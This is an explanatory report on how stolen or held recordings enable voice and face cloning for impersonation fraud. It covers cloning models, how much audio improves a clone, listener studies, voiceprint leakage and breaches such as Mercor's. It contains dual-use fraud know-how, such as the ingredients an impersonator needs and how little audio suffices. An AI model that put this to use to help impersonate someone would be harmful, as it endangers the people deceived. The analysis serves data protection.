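# Securing private data that makes high-fidelity impersonation of individuals possible

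## What an impersonator needs and who holds it

A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. Software produces it from written text and a recording of that person, called a reference recording. Similar software imitates faces from photographs or video. People who are losing their speech use clones to keep talking in their own voice, studios use them for narration, and criminals use them to pose as a victim's daughter or chief executive. Hospitals, banks, call centres, recruiters, research groups and phone owners hold recordings of real people, nearly always for reasons unrelated to impersonation.

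Restricting the cloning software, checking callers more carefully, and restricting the recordings can each reduce impersonation. Data controls restrict the recordings by limiting who can obtain them or what anyone can make from them. The value of these controls depends on what an impersonator gains from a recording they would otherwise lack, which is easier to judge with some idea of how cloning works.

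### How a recording becomes new speech

*PilotTTS* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical cloning model. The user supplies a text and a few seconds of reference recording. The software cuts the text into small units called tokens. An encoder, a neural network that tells speakers apart, reduces the recording to a speaker embedding, which is a list of numbers that comes out similar for recordings of the same person. Another encoder extracts the manner of speaking, such as pace and intonation. A language model of the kind that writes text takes all this as input and predicts a sequence of speech tokens, 25 for each second of sound. A decoder turns these tokens into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time, using the embedding and the reference recording again to get the timbre right. A last network converts the spectrogram into sound.

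The text can be anything because of how the team trained the model. For each training sentence, drawn from about 200,000 hours of publicly available speech, they gave the model a different recording of the same speaker as its reference. The words in that recording did not help, so the model had to learn what stays constant when one person says different things.

A clone made this way, with no further training, is called an instant or "zero-shot" clone. *Selective Classifier-Free Guidance for Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* (Zheng and Maleki, 2025) defines zero-shot cloning as cloning from a single sample of the speaker's voice. The paper also describes the usual measure of how close a clone is to the real voice, speaker similarity, which is the cosine similarity between the speaker embeddings of the real and synthetic audio. To make a fine-tuned clone, somebody trains part of the model further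 on minutes or hours of one person's speech, so that the voice is stored in the model's weights.

Fine-tuning a voice clone used to take considerable extra labour, but it no longer does. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner et al., 2026) describes a commercial Turkish system that makes both instant and fine-tuned clones. The instant clones accept 3 to 30 seconds of audio. The fine-tuned clones, which come closer to the target, need one to five minutes of speech and about two minutes of training on a single data-centre processor. A clip of a few seconds is too short for fine-tuning but long enough for an instant clone, so holders of recordings can't treat short ones as harmless.

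### Models that anyone can download

Companies that run voice cloning on their own servers can set conditions for its use. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's model clones a voice from 30 seconds of audio after a consent check. The Turkish system requires the voice's owner to read a random sentence aloud before it builds a fine-tuned clone, but for an instant clone it accepts the user's claim that the speaker agreed.

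An open model has no such gate, because anyone can download its weights and run it without the developer's supervision. Several current ones date from 2026:

- Qwen3-TTS, from the Chinese laboratory Qwen, appeared in January under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits almost any use including commercial use. It supports instant and fine-tuned cloning, according to the blogger duarteocarmo, in *TTS doesn't suck anymore*.
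- *VoxCPM2* followed in April, also under Apache 2.0, and covers 30 languages.
- Breeze TTS 2 put its weights online on August 25 under a research and non-commercial licence, as reported in Pinggy's *best open source self hosted text to speech models*.
- ZONOS3-Mini arrived in November. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, got it to generate speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone and a MacBook Air. The download page, Zyphra's *ZONOS3-Mini*, gives the licence as Apache 2.0.

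The list could be much longer. In late November 2026 the comparison site tts-bench covered 99 text-to-speech models, though not all of them clone voices. The licences matter to companies, but a non-commercial clause does not stop a fraudster who already has the model file from using it.

### Four ingredients

A good clone is still only a sound file. To deceive anyone with it, an impersonator draws on four things.

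An impersonator needs four things. The first is a sample of the person's voice or appearance. The second is a verified link between that sample and a name. An unlabelled clip can be cloned just as well, but the impersonator won't know whose voice it is, and a clone made from a mislabelled clip will sound like the wrong person. The third is knowledge of the person's affairs, such as relatives' names, a nickname, a payment due on Friday or the answer to the bank's security question. The fourth is a channel to the victim, who is usually someone other than the person being impersonated. A phone number is enough, but a hijacked messaging account works better because the request arrives from where the victim expects it.

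Cloning software supplies none of the four, but it extends the first by turning a recording of a person saying one thing into a means of making them appear to say anything. The other three come from elsewhere, and many frauds succeed with only those, by text message. An impersonator who has a flawless voice but lacks the relevant knowledge may well fail at the victim's first question. So the danger in a collection of recordings depends heavily on what other data its holder keeps with the audio.

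### Voice banks

A voice bank is a collection of recorded voices kept for making synthetic speech, for patients, actors or research. The patients often have motor neurone disease (MND; its most common form is ALS), which gradually takes away movement and often speech. MND Australia's patient guide, *Voice and message banking*, covers two practices. In message banking, a person records fixed phrases such as "I love you" for later playback. In voice banking, the recordings are used to make a synthetic voice that can say things the person didn't record.

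Building a synthetic voice takes far less recorded speech than it used to. When the company CereProc built a voice for the film critic Roger Ebert in 2010, it had hours of broadcast-quality recordings because of his profession, which *Making my voice and owning its future* treats as a special case. Services that build a voice from banked messages usually ask for at least 800 good ones, according to AT3 Center's *ALS Awareness*. For patients who submit existing recordings instead, ALS Rocky Mountain's *Voice and Message Banking* (2024) gives 5 minutes as the minimum and 15 to 20 as ideal. Current instant cloning needs less than a minute. Because patients record in quiet rooms specifically for machine use, a voice bank tends to hold some of the cleanest speech per person of any collection.

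The experience of the Australian television director Ian Barry shows how an old recording can be used to recreate a lost voice. In *Banking on My Voice* (Barry and El-Wahsh, 2025), he writes that his speech began to slur slightly in 2008 and that he wasn't diagnosed until 2015. He first tried voice banking in 2024, recording 50 set phrases and some of his own, but the software reproduced the slow, blurred speech he had by then. Hearing it was so painful that he wondered whether to go on. In 2025 his speech pathologist introduced him to ElevenLabs, a commercial cloning service that needed only a short sample from before his illness. He had one from an old interview, and the resulting clone closely resembled the voice he had lost.

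Nobody made that interview for medical use. A strict rule of deleting old recordings would have left him without his voice, a real harm that advocates of deletion seldom face in person. Barry grants that people will misuse the technology but argues that societies do not withhold beneficial technologies for that reason. This seems right as an argument against abolishing voice banks, but it doesn't settle how carefully a bank should guard what it holds.

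The benefit of voice cloning is also hard to separate technically from the danger, because a clone that convinces a patient's family will do so whoever types the words. In *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026) recorded 34 patients at a cancer hospital in Bengaluru before tongue surgery. Eight recordings were unusable as references, even though the team made them in a sound-treated room. The team cloned the other 26 voices from recordings that averaged 41 seconds, then asked patients and relatives to rate statements about the result, including that they would take the voice for the patient's own over the telephone. The statements about identity and trust were among those that scored highest, which is the result both a hospital and a fraudster would want.

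The Bengaluru team also handled patients' data carefully. They ran an open model offline on a workstation without a graphics processor, replaced the patients' names with record numbers and sent no audio to any outside service. A developer can't control how others use an open model to clone voices, but a hospital can use one to clone a voice without giving the recording to a company.

### Collections that exist for other reasons

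Banks and other institutions that recognise customers by voice collect biometric enrolment recordings. To enrol, the customer repeats a phrase or talks for perhaps half a minute. Later calls then go faster for both sides, and some fraudsters fail the voice check. The recordings are short and often of telephone quality, but their link to a name is strong because the institution has normally checked who the customer is.

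Companies record calls to settle disputes, train staff and satisfy regulators, and customers benefit when a recording proves what an agent promised. One call may hold a few minutes of the customer's voice, mixed with the agent's and limited to the phone line's narrow frequency range. Companies collect more audio of regular callers, and far more of their own agents. The words are often as useful to an impersonator as the voice, because callers read out addresses, account details and security answers.

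A recorded job interview lets an employer compare candidates on the same questions and saves candidates a trip. The recording typically contains at least several minutes of one person speaking while facing the camera, often in a quiet room with a headset. The recruiter stores it with the candidate's CV, phone number and e-mail address, and few collections outside a person's own devices hold as much in one place.

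Speech data for training AI serve developers and, less directly, everyone who wants a speech recogniser that understands their accent. After filtering, Saygili and colleagues' training set of real YouTube speech held 1,772 hours in 19,969 groups, each roughly one speaker, or a little over five minutes per group. Other collections come from volunteers, who may not have foreseen how their clips would be used. *OSynth* (2026), a test of how well AI understands meetings, used clips from Common Voice, a public collection of donated speech, as reference recordings for its synthetic participants, which the licence allowed. *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?* (2026) notes that a Creative Commons licence permits reuse of a recording but is not the speaker's consent to cloning. Public research sets often carry no names, but a firm that pays people to record speech may also hold their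 identity documents and bank details.

People keep private archives of video, voicemail and messages, and families value them most after a death or an illness. The recordings range from a single voicemail greeting to many hours, and their quality varies widely. MND Australia tells patients that a service may be able to build a voice from old family videos, but that results vary with the quality and amount of audio. An impersonator who steals an archive can tolerate mediocre audio, because the accompanying messages show who trusts whom and how they talk to each other, and a stolen account lets the impersonator contact those people directly.

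| Collection | Sound or look | Link to a name | Knowledge of affairs | Channel to a victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice bank | Strong | Strong | Some: illness, personal phrases | Weak |
| Biometric enrolment | Modest | Very strong | Weak | Weak, except to the institution itself |
| Call-centre audio | Modest | Strong | Strong on one account | Weak, except to the company itself |
| Recorded job interviews | Strong, with face | Strong | Career and employers | Some: employers and referees |
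| AI training data | Often strong | Weak in public sets, strong for paid contributors | Weak | Weak |
| Private archive | Uneven | Strong | Very strong | Very strong |

These ratings describe typical cases, and a particular holder may keep more or less. They also assume that the person's voice is not already public. In *Custom Voices With Qwen3-TTS*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes needing only 28 seconds of his own conference talk to try out a clone of his voice. For someone whose voice is already public, a leak adds little to the first column but may add a great deal to the other three.

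### Recordings, voiceprints and passwords

Some institutions discard the voice recording and keep a voiceprint, a numerical record that they use to recognise the speaker. In modern systems the voiceprint is usually a speaker embedding. When somebody calls, the system computes a new embedding and accepts the caller if it is similar enough to the stored one. Saygili and colleagues use the same comparison to check consent. In a small test with 13 speakers, the comparison rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of impostor pairs at their chosen threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common, and a system with a rate of 50% does no better than chance.

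A voiceprint contains much less than a recording. It doesn't hold the words, and Li and colleagues note that an embedding also loses pace, intonation and fine detail of timbre. But a stolen voiceprint may now be enough to clone a voice. ZONOS3-Mini can clone a voice from a list of 192 numbers without the recording, and in its developers' tests those clones scored closer to the speaker than clones made from the audio itself. Qwen3-TTS can also work from an embedding alone.

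Both models need numbers from the encoder they were built around, and encoders differ in both the scale of their numbers and what each number means. Dange and colleagues scored the same clones with three encoders and got average similarities of 0.93, 0.97 and 0.81. A thief would therefore have to translate a voiceprint from a bank's system before using it in a cloning model, and a bank would be unwise to assume that nobody could do this.

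EPFL's *What your voice gives away* (2026) points out that a voice cannot easily be changed, so unlike a password, it can't simply be replaced after a leak. A bank can delete its voiceprints and compute new ones with a different encoder, which makes the stolen ones useless against that bank. But the customer will still enrol with the same voice, and a clone made from a leaked recording may match the new voiceprint as well as it matched the old one. Even a voice that changes offers little protection, because old recordings can still be used to clone it. Barry's speech had been deteriorating for about seventeen years when a short recording from before his illness was used to recreate a voice he recognised as his own.

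## How much a longer or better recording improves a clone

A thief who copies a private archive may get hours of somebody's voice, while a stranger working from public material may have only ten seconds. The extra audio improves the clone, but most of the measured gain comes within the first half-minute. Fine-tuning a model on a minute or more of speech brings a second gain. There is no good evidence that more than a few minutes helps. In one large listening test, clones made from a single short recording were already about three quarters as effective as genuine recordings at persuading people that they were hearing the same speaker, which leaves less room for better audio to improve the result.

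### What a similarity score measures

Most of the evidence comes as speaker similarity, the cosine similarity between the speaker embedding of the clone, $\mathbf{c}$, and that of a real recording of the target, $\mathbf{r}$:

$$s = \frac{\mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\|\mathbf{c}\|\,\|\mathbf{r}\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the lists' size, so the score depends only on their direction. A score of 1 means the two embeddings point the same way, and a score near 0 means they point in unrelated directions.

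A clone that scores 0.7 in one paper isn't necessarily better than one that scores 0.6 in another, because encoders differ in scale, as the clones of the Bengaluru cancer patients showed. The encoder can even change how the software ranks. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models. Clones from NAVA scored higher than clones from XTTS-v2 with one encoder (0.62 against 0.58) but lower with another (0.85 against 0.92).

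Papers also differ in which real recording they compare the clone with. Some use the reference recording, so a clone scores higher if it copies the room and the microphone along with the voice. Others use a different recording of the same person, which usually gives lower scores but is closer to what an impersonator needs, since the victim has normally never heard the reference.

Even a perfect clone would not score 1 for similarity to a real recording, because two real recordings of the same person don't either. For *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 20 standard Mandarin speakers with three systems, giving each system about 20 seconds of speech per person. They then compared three-second pieces of real and cloned speech. With ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used encoder, two real pieces from the same speaker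 had an average similarity of about 0.66. A real piece and a cloned one had about 0.58, so by this measure the clones were only about 0.08 short of matching real speech.

### From one second to two minutes

Mikheev and colleagues added the ability to speak in a chosen voice to a model that generates video with sound. In 82 test runs, the output sounded more like the chosen voice as the reference recording grew from about one second to four, and longer recordings added almost nothing. But the team had trained the model only on references of four seconds or less, so the plateau may have little to do with how much speech it takes to capture a voice.

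Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MambaVoiceCloning*, had people rather than an encoder rate clones for similarity on the usual five-point scale. Clones made from 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds of speech averaged 3.87, 3.94, 4.02 and 4.03. Each average has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the results for two and eight seconds overlap slightly. The team tested nothing longer than eight seconds. Their model averages the whole reference recording into a single list of numbers before it generates any speech, so extra seconds can make that average steadier but can't add detail that the list can't hold.

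In *RSE-TTS*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that clones kept improving as recordings lengthened to 24 seconds. They took one recording from each of 30 speakers and cut excerpts of about 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds from its start. Their model generated the same four sentences from each excerpt, and they scored the results for similarity to a different real recording of the speaker. Average similarity rose from 0.378 at 3 seconds to 0.448 at 6, 0.518 at 12 and 0.569 at 24. The first two doublings each added 0.07 and the third added 0.05, so the gains were shrinking by 24 seconds but had not stopped. All 30 speakers had better clones at 24 seconds than at 3.

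If anything, this experiment understates the effect. The model also receives an ordinary speaker embedding, which the team always computed from the full 24 seconds. The three-second clones therefore drew on audio that an impersonator with only three seconds would not have.

Saygili and colleagues reported similar gains in November 2026 for Alania-2, their Turkish system. With four speakers, the similarity of instant clones rose from 0.56 at 5 seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds. The model failed on longer recordings. A speech recogniser got nearly half the characters of the generated speech wrong at 60 seconds and 90% wrong at 120 seconds. The company therefore recommends 20 to 30 seconds, and when a customer uploads more, the software selects the cleanest 20 seconds.

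The gains run out at 4 seconds in one system and at 6 to 8 seconds in another, while two more were still improving at 20 seconds or later. These limits probably come from the models and not from human voices, since a model can use only as much of a reference as its design holds and its training prepared it for. The results also depend on which recording the clone is compared with. A few seconds may be enough to match the clip they came from, but matching a different recording requires whatever stays the same in a person's speech from one occasion to the next, and a longer sample shows more of that. Both teams that found longer-lasting gains used a different recording for comparison.

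Audio beyond the first four seconds is therefore still worth protecting despite the plateau, since the next model may well use it. But ten hours of stolen audio do not improve a clone in proportion to their length. With an instant-cloning model like Alania-2, the thief still has to choose half a minute of it to use.

### Which half-minute

Being able to choose which part of a recording to clone from is an advantage. When Saygili and colleagues made clones from the cleanest 20 seconds of a recording instead of the first 20, similarity rose from 0.637 to 0.672 and the share of wrong characters fell by a quarter. The gain in similarity is small, and the team advises against reading much into differences below about 0.05.

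Noise does more obvious harm. When background noise was only 12 decibels below the speech, or about a sixteenth of its power, Alania-2 skipped between 29% and 49% of the words it was supposed to say. But poor audio is only a partial protection. Mikheev and colleagues found that removing noise from the reference recording before cloning improved clones from noisy or amateur recordings, although it slightly hurt those from studio recordings.

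The language of the recording can matter more than its length. When Alania-2 produced Turkish speech from an English recording, similarity was only 0.41. The same team trained a model more than four times as large on the same data, and it reached 0.64 on that task. That gain of 0.23 is about twice what instant clones gained from a longer reference in the same study, so an impersonator may gain more from better software than from more audio. In Mikheev and colleagues' system, a language mismatch lowered similarity by only about 0.05. Somebody whose public talks are all in English may have a little protection against a fake call to their parents in Turkish, unless the impersonator also has family videos of them speaking Turkish.

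A clone also imitates how the person was speaking in the reference recording. Ma and colleagues used recordings of the same people reading the same passage normally, fast, slowly and at a high pitch, and had their model generate new sentences from each. Sentences generated from the fast reading were 7% shorter in duration than those from the normal reading, and those from the slow reading were 13% longer. The high-pitched reading raised the pitch of the new sentences by six semitones (half an octave).

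The model clearly carries over some of the delivery in the reference recording, which seems to be one of the better arguments for guarding an archive even when a person's voice is already public. A clone made from a conference talk would sound odd in a frightened call from a police station. A private archive may hold recordings of the same person crying, or talking quietly to a child. None of these studies tested whether a reference with the right emotion deceives more people.

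### Training on minutes of speech

An archive also holds the one to five minutes of speech that Alania-2 needs for fine-tuning. Saygili and colleagues tested fine-tuned clones with four speakers, five texts and three random variations of each. These clones averaged 0.770 in similarity, compared with 0.651 for instant clones of the same people. The gain of 0.12 is more than twice the smallest difference the team considers safe to interpret, and slightly more than instant clones gained when the recording was lengthened from 5 to 30 seconds. The fine-tuned clones were a little less clear, with 2.6% of characters wrong, compared with 1.9% for the instant clones.

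Even more speech may not improve the clones further. For one speaker, the team trained one clone on 78 seconds of speech and another on 580 seconds, and the first scored higher, 0.72 against 0.68. They say that at this scale, using speech from the right recording session matters more than how much speech is used. A difference of 0.04 for one person is very weak evidence that ten minutes is worse than one, but somewhat stronger evidence that it isn't much better.

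The same explanation casts some doubt on the gain of 0.12. The software sets aside a tenth of the customer's upload and scores a new clone by comparing it with that tenth, which was often recorded in the same room and with the same microphone as the rest. A clone that has picked up the sound of the room therefore scores higher, though this would not help it convince a victim on the telephone. The useful part of the gain may be smaller than 0.12.

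Four speakers is a very small sample, and the authors work for the company that sells the system, which has an interest in showing that its fine-tuned clones are worth having, though they also report many unflattering results. A bigger problem for judging the risk is that they have not yet played the clones to a panel of listeners. The study shows that fine-tuning moves a clone closer to its target, as measured by an encoder, but it can't show how many more people would believe the clone.

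### How often strangers hear the same person

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) has the largest set of human judgements, with 124,876 answers from 1,290 listeners about the voices of 100 American public figures. In each trial, a listener heard a real recording and then a second one, and said whether both came from the same speaker. The recordings averaged about 12 seconds. In some trials the second recording was a clone that a commercial system had made from one real recording, and in others it was that real recording itself. Comparing the two kinds of trial therefore shows what a voice loses when software copies it.

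| Second recording | Listeners who said "same person" |
|---|---|
| Another part of the first recording | 91% |
| A different real recording of the same speaker | 69% |
| A clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| A real recording of a different speaker | 26% |
| A clone of a different speaker | 27% |

Replacing a real recording with its clone lowered the result by 10 percentage points, from 69% to 59%. A flawless clone would presumably do about as well as a fresh recording of the real person, so better recordings and better software together could add roughly 10 points at most on this test.

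The gap between 69% and 91% has another cause. People sound different on another day, in another room or on another subject, and listeners often mistake this for a change of speaker. An impersonator could close some of the gap by cloning the recording the listener has just heard, but outside a laboratory, a victim seldom has a recording to compare with the clone.

Listeners sometimes say "same" about two different people, as the bottom rows of the table show. Compared with that baseline, a real recording of the right speaker raised the share of "same" answers by 43 points and a clone raised it by 32. The three-quarters figure is the ratio of these two increases.

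Some clones failed despite these averages. For 26% of the clone pairs, most listeners thought they heard two different people, compared with 17% of the pairs with two different real recordings of the same person. Only about ten people judged each clone pair, so some of those majorities were due to chance. A private archive may be most useful to an impersonator when the first clip gives a poor clone, because the impersonator can try again with another clip. Tang and Groh did not test that, and they used a single cloning system for their main results and included no private individuals.

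In their data, similarity scores only loosely matched listeners' judgments. They scored the same pairs with eleven encoders and checked how well each encoder's scores predicted the share of listeners who said "same". After adjustment for random disagreement among listeners, the best encoder explained 61% of the variation between pairs, and ECAPA-TDNN, the encoder behind the Alania-2 figures, explained 59%. A given rise in the score also went with a smaller rise in "same" answers for synthetic voices than for real ones. An increase from 0.65 to 0.77 therefore suggests a better clone, but nobody can calculate from it how many more people the clone would deceive.

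Listeners were easier to convince in an earlier experiment. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people from two short recordings each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners without mentioning that some voices might be artificial. The typical listener judged a clone and a real clip of the person cloned to be the same speaker 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for clips of two different people with similar voices.

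The higher rates are probably due more to the recordings than to the clones. Each speaker in this experiment recorded all their clips through the same web application, so the clips probably shared a room and a microphone, whereas Tang and Groh took theirs from separate interviews and podcasts. The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, since one gives medians and the other averages. But in both experiments, clones made from very little audio passed as the real speaker more often than not.

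### Whether the voice sounds human

A listener who accepts the likeness may still notice that the voice is artificial. Barrington and colleagues tested this with a further 300 people, who heard one clip at a time. The listeners judged 39% of the clones and only 67% of the real voices to be human.

Longer clips and unscripted clips were easier to judge. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for clips of people reading aloud, 77% for clips of people speaking freely and 83% for clips that combined the two. The freely spoken clips also tended to be longer, and the team could not separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech.

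In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) also used ElevenLabs but gave it about four minutes of speech for each of 40 voices. In their first test of these clones, 50 listeners labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human. A second test added artificial voices that copied nobody. Another 50 listeners labelled 70% of the clones, 72% of the real voices and only 39% of the added voices as human.

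Barrington and colleagues' clones, made from two short recordings, passed as human 28 percentage points less often than real voices did. Lavan and colleagues' clones, made from four minutes of audio, passed only 2 to 4 points less often. The extra audio may not explain the difference, because the studies also used different kinds of clips. Lavan and colleagues used only single sentences read aloud, and they removed background noise, breaths and clicks from every clip, including the real voices, which took away some of the cues that make a real speaker sound real. Barrington and colleagues did much less editing and included free speech, which listeners judge most accurately. These differences could account for the whole gap, and neither team varied the amount of audio it cloned from. Lavan and colleagues also didn't test whether the clones resembled their targets, which a voice can fail to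 do even if it sounds human.

Cloning software seems to reproduce some speakers' voices less faithfully than others. Yang and colleagues cloned the voices of 20 people who speak Mandarin with heavy regional accents, along with those of the 20 standard speakers, and asked 67 listeners how closely each clone resembled the original. The listeners found the clones of accented speakers less like the originals. The difference was clear for two of the three cloning systems and absent for the third.

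The similarity scores, however, showed no reliable difference between the two groups once the team allowed for how much each person's real recordings vary. Listeners also found the clones easier to understand than the real speakers, especially when the real speaker had an accent, which suggests that the software had made the accent more standard. For these speakers, a longer recording or fine-tuning might reproduce more of the accent and so improve the clone by more than the averages suggest, but this is a guess, because every speaker in the experiment supplied about 20 seconds.

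### Listeners who know the speaker

Unlike a mother who gets a call from her supposed son, most participants in these experiments did not have decades of experience with the voice they heard. In 78% of the judgements that Tang and Groh collected, the listener failed to pick the speaker's name from four options, even though all of the speakers were public figures.

Knowing a person's voice could make a clone of it either harder or easier to detect. Earlier research reviewed by Tang and Groh found that people who know a voice are less likely to mistake two recordings of it for two speakers. A relative may therefore overlook a bad line or a hoarse voice that would make a stranger suspicious. But a relative also has far more to compare the clone with and may notice a wrong pause or an odd vowel.

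Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026), in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, come closest to testing listeners of this kind. They had an animated character speak in the cloned voice of a lecturer to 17 of the lecturer's students, and in the cloned voices of two online creators to 65 of the creators' followers. In written comments, the followers often recognised the voice but stressed how it differed from the real one. Little of the speaker's personality came across either. Among the followers, only the character's extraversion moved closer to that of the real person when it used the familiar voice.

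This is weak evidence that people who know the speaker are harder to fool. The team did not ask whether anyone would have believed the clone, and everyone could see that an animated character was speaking. One of their two cloning models, XTTS-v2, scored below the newer Qwen3-TTS on all three encoders in Mikheev and colleagues' comparison.

The high ratings that the patients and relatives in Bengaluru gave their clones suggest the opposite, but these listeners knew they were hearing a clone and had strong reasons to want it to work.

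Better recordings may matter most when the listener is a close relative. They could gain perhaps 10 points with strangers. Nobody has measured the starting point for close relatives, but small errors in accent or timing might count for much more with them. Lavan and colleagues note that how favourably people judge the clone of a voice they know depends on how much they think it resembles the original. In a real call, however, a better recording may matter less. Barrington and colleagues point out that participants in an experiment give the voice their full attention. A parent who has just heard that her son is in custody probably doesn't, so a mediocre clone may be enough.

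### Faces and message archives

The evidence on faces is older and doesn't show how much a fake improves when its maker has an hour of footage instead of a portrait. Barrington and colleagues summarise several studies from 2021 to 2024 that tested how well people recognise existing fakes. People did no better than chance at telling photographs of real faces from artificial ones. With video, the results ranged from slightly better than chance to at least 80% correct, the latter for fabricated political speeches.

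None of the newer experiments varied the footage either. Mikheev and colleagues' system generates talking video with a cloned voice, but it takes a reference only for the voice and generates the picture from a written description. Kuch and colleagues used animated characters that did not depict the speakers. The characters' stiff facial movements drew more comments than anything else in the study, which suggests that a poor face can undermine a recognisable voice. A family archive plausibly improves the face, since software has to invent any angle or expression that its source images don't show, but how much it helps is unknown.

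A message archive does not improve the sound of a cloned voice, but it can help the impersonator work out what to say. The experiment with the lecturer and the online creators suggests that a familiar voice alone does not reproduce the rest of the person. Barrington and colleagues advise suspicious listeners to keep the caller talking and ask open questions. That should work well against a caller with a prepared script, but less well against one who can search years of the family's messages for the answer or have a language model draft a reply in the supposed son's usual style.

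None of these studies measured how often such an impersonator would succeed. Still, better audio seems to add at most about 10 percentage points with strangers, while one wrong answer to a relative's question can end the call, so the messages in many stolen archives may well be more dangerous than the recordings.

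## How collections of voices and faces have leaked

The collections that leaked between 2024 and 2026 differed widely in what their holders had kept, and so in what a thief could take. One held millions of voice recordings, with no names reported among them. Another held licence photographs with names, addresses and dates of birth, but no audio. Holders almost never disclose how much of each person's speech was leaked, so outsiders can only estimate it from file counts and sizes.

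### Mercor

Mercor, a San Francisco startup, recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and other specialists to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Lawyers suing the company allege in Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach* that it gathered recorded interviews, facial biometric data, background checks, and tax and bank details on one platform. They say it also held screenshots that monitoring software took on workers' own computers.

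The intruders got in through LiteLLM, a free, open-source library that Mercor used but had not written. It lets a program use more than a hundred language models through one interface. Developers download it nearly 95 million times a month, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. In March 2026 somebody published two versions containing malicious code, and investigators have linked the attack to a group called TeamPCP. The LiteLLM project says an attacker may have taken over an account with the right to publish new versions, Smalley reports in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

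On machines that installed either version, the code searched for cloud keys, server logins and database passwords and sent them to the attackers. The project removed the code within hours of discovering it, but stolen keys keep working until their owners replace them. At other victims, the security firm Wiz saw the group test which stolen keys still worked and, within 24 hours, start listing the storage and databases those keys could open (Hartman, 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*). A company in that position has about a day to replace every key on the affected machines.

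Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter of 25 June to the people affected, gives the period of access as 24 to 30 March and confirms that the intruder downloaded data. Mercor describes its detection as quick, though the intrusion may have lasted a week. Hartman repeats a report that the intruder entered with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service that links a company's machines in a private network. This would fit the kind of data the malware collected, but Mercor's letter doesn't mention such a credential.

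An extortion gang called Lapsus$ then claimed the theft on its website. According to Hartman, the gang said it had taken about four terabytes, made up of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents such as passports. Smalley reported that the gang claimed only hundreds of gigabytes. Nolan could not establish how the gang had obtained the data, though researchers at Wiz believed the gang had begun working with TeamPCP.

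The gang also posted samples, which according to Nolan included apparent workplace messages, internal support tickets and two videos that seemed to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI. The videos make it fairly likely that the gang had at least some interviews. They are weak evidence that it had three terabytes of interviews, and a gang that wants a ransom has a strong reason to exaggerate how much it stole.

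Mercor has disclosed little about what the thieves took. Its letter has a space for the type of data each recipient lost, but that space is blank in the copy on the Massachusetts government's website. In a public statement the same day, Mercor (2026) said the breach affected sensitive information for only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It also said it had no evidence of fraudulent use and that the breach had not affected employees' data. Mercor does not mention interview videos or passports in either document, so it has neither confirmed nor denied the most worrying part of the gang's claim.

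The company's account and the gang's could both be true. Nolan equates a terabyte with roughly 1,000 hours of video. At that rate, three terabytes would hold 6,000 half-hour interviews, or one each for about 0.1% of Mercor's experts, though the half-hour is a guess and video files vary enormously in size. Mercor also doesn't define "sensitive". A company might well use that word for Social Security numbers and bank details but not for recordings of people discussing their careers.

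In a more alarming version that has spread widely, the thieves took studio-quality voice samples from 40,000 contractors. This version comes from ORAVYS's *4TB of voice samples were just stolen from 40,000 AI contractors*, a blog post by a company that sells checks for fake audio. The title is wrong even by the gang's reported list, in which nearly a quarter of the four terabytes was source code. The post also dates the gang's announcement to 4 April, three days after Hartman described it. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reports a lawsuit that gives 40,000 as the number of people whose data Mercor allegedly failed to protect. Neither Mercor's statements nor the gang's reported list supports the claim about voice samples.

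If an interview did leak, its recording quality hardly matters, since a few minutes of ordinary speech are enough for a good voice clone. The documents matter more because, if the gang's description is accurate, a buyer could get a person's face and voice along with a passport that identifies them and a CV with their contact details. The buyer would still need somebody to deceive, and a CV often names past employers, who could be targets.

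The plaintiffs in the suit that ClaimDepot covers also allege that Mercor did not encrypt sensitive data or require a second proof of identity at login. Mercor has denied the claims against it and called them speculative, according to teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Even if Mercor did not require a second proof, that may not explain the theft. A second proof helps when somebody steals an employee's password, but the malware collected, among other things, keys that programs use with nobody present to confirm a login.

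Mercor also lost business because of the breach. According to teiss, Meta ended its work with the company after a security review. Mercor said in its June statement that all the frontier laboratories had increased their work with it. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier laboratory.

### Recordings left open to the internet

Fowler (2025), a security researcher who looks for exposed databases, found 1,605,345 audio files stored by Hello Gym in a database without a password or encryption. Hello Gym is a Minnesota company that provides telephone and sales software to gyms in the United States and Canada. *Gym Communications Platform Exposed 1.6 Million Calls and Voicemails* describes the files as calls and voice messages from 2020 to 2025. Fowler listened to a small sample and heard callers give their names, phone numbers and reasons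 for calling, most often a billing problem, new payment details or a membership renewal.

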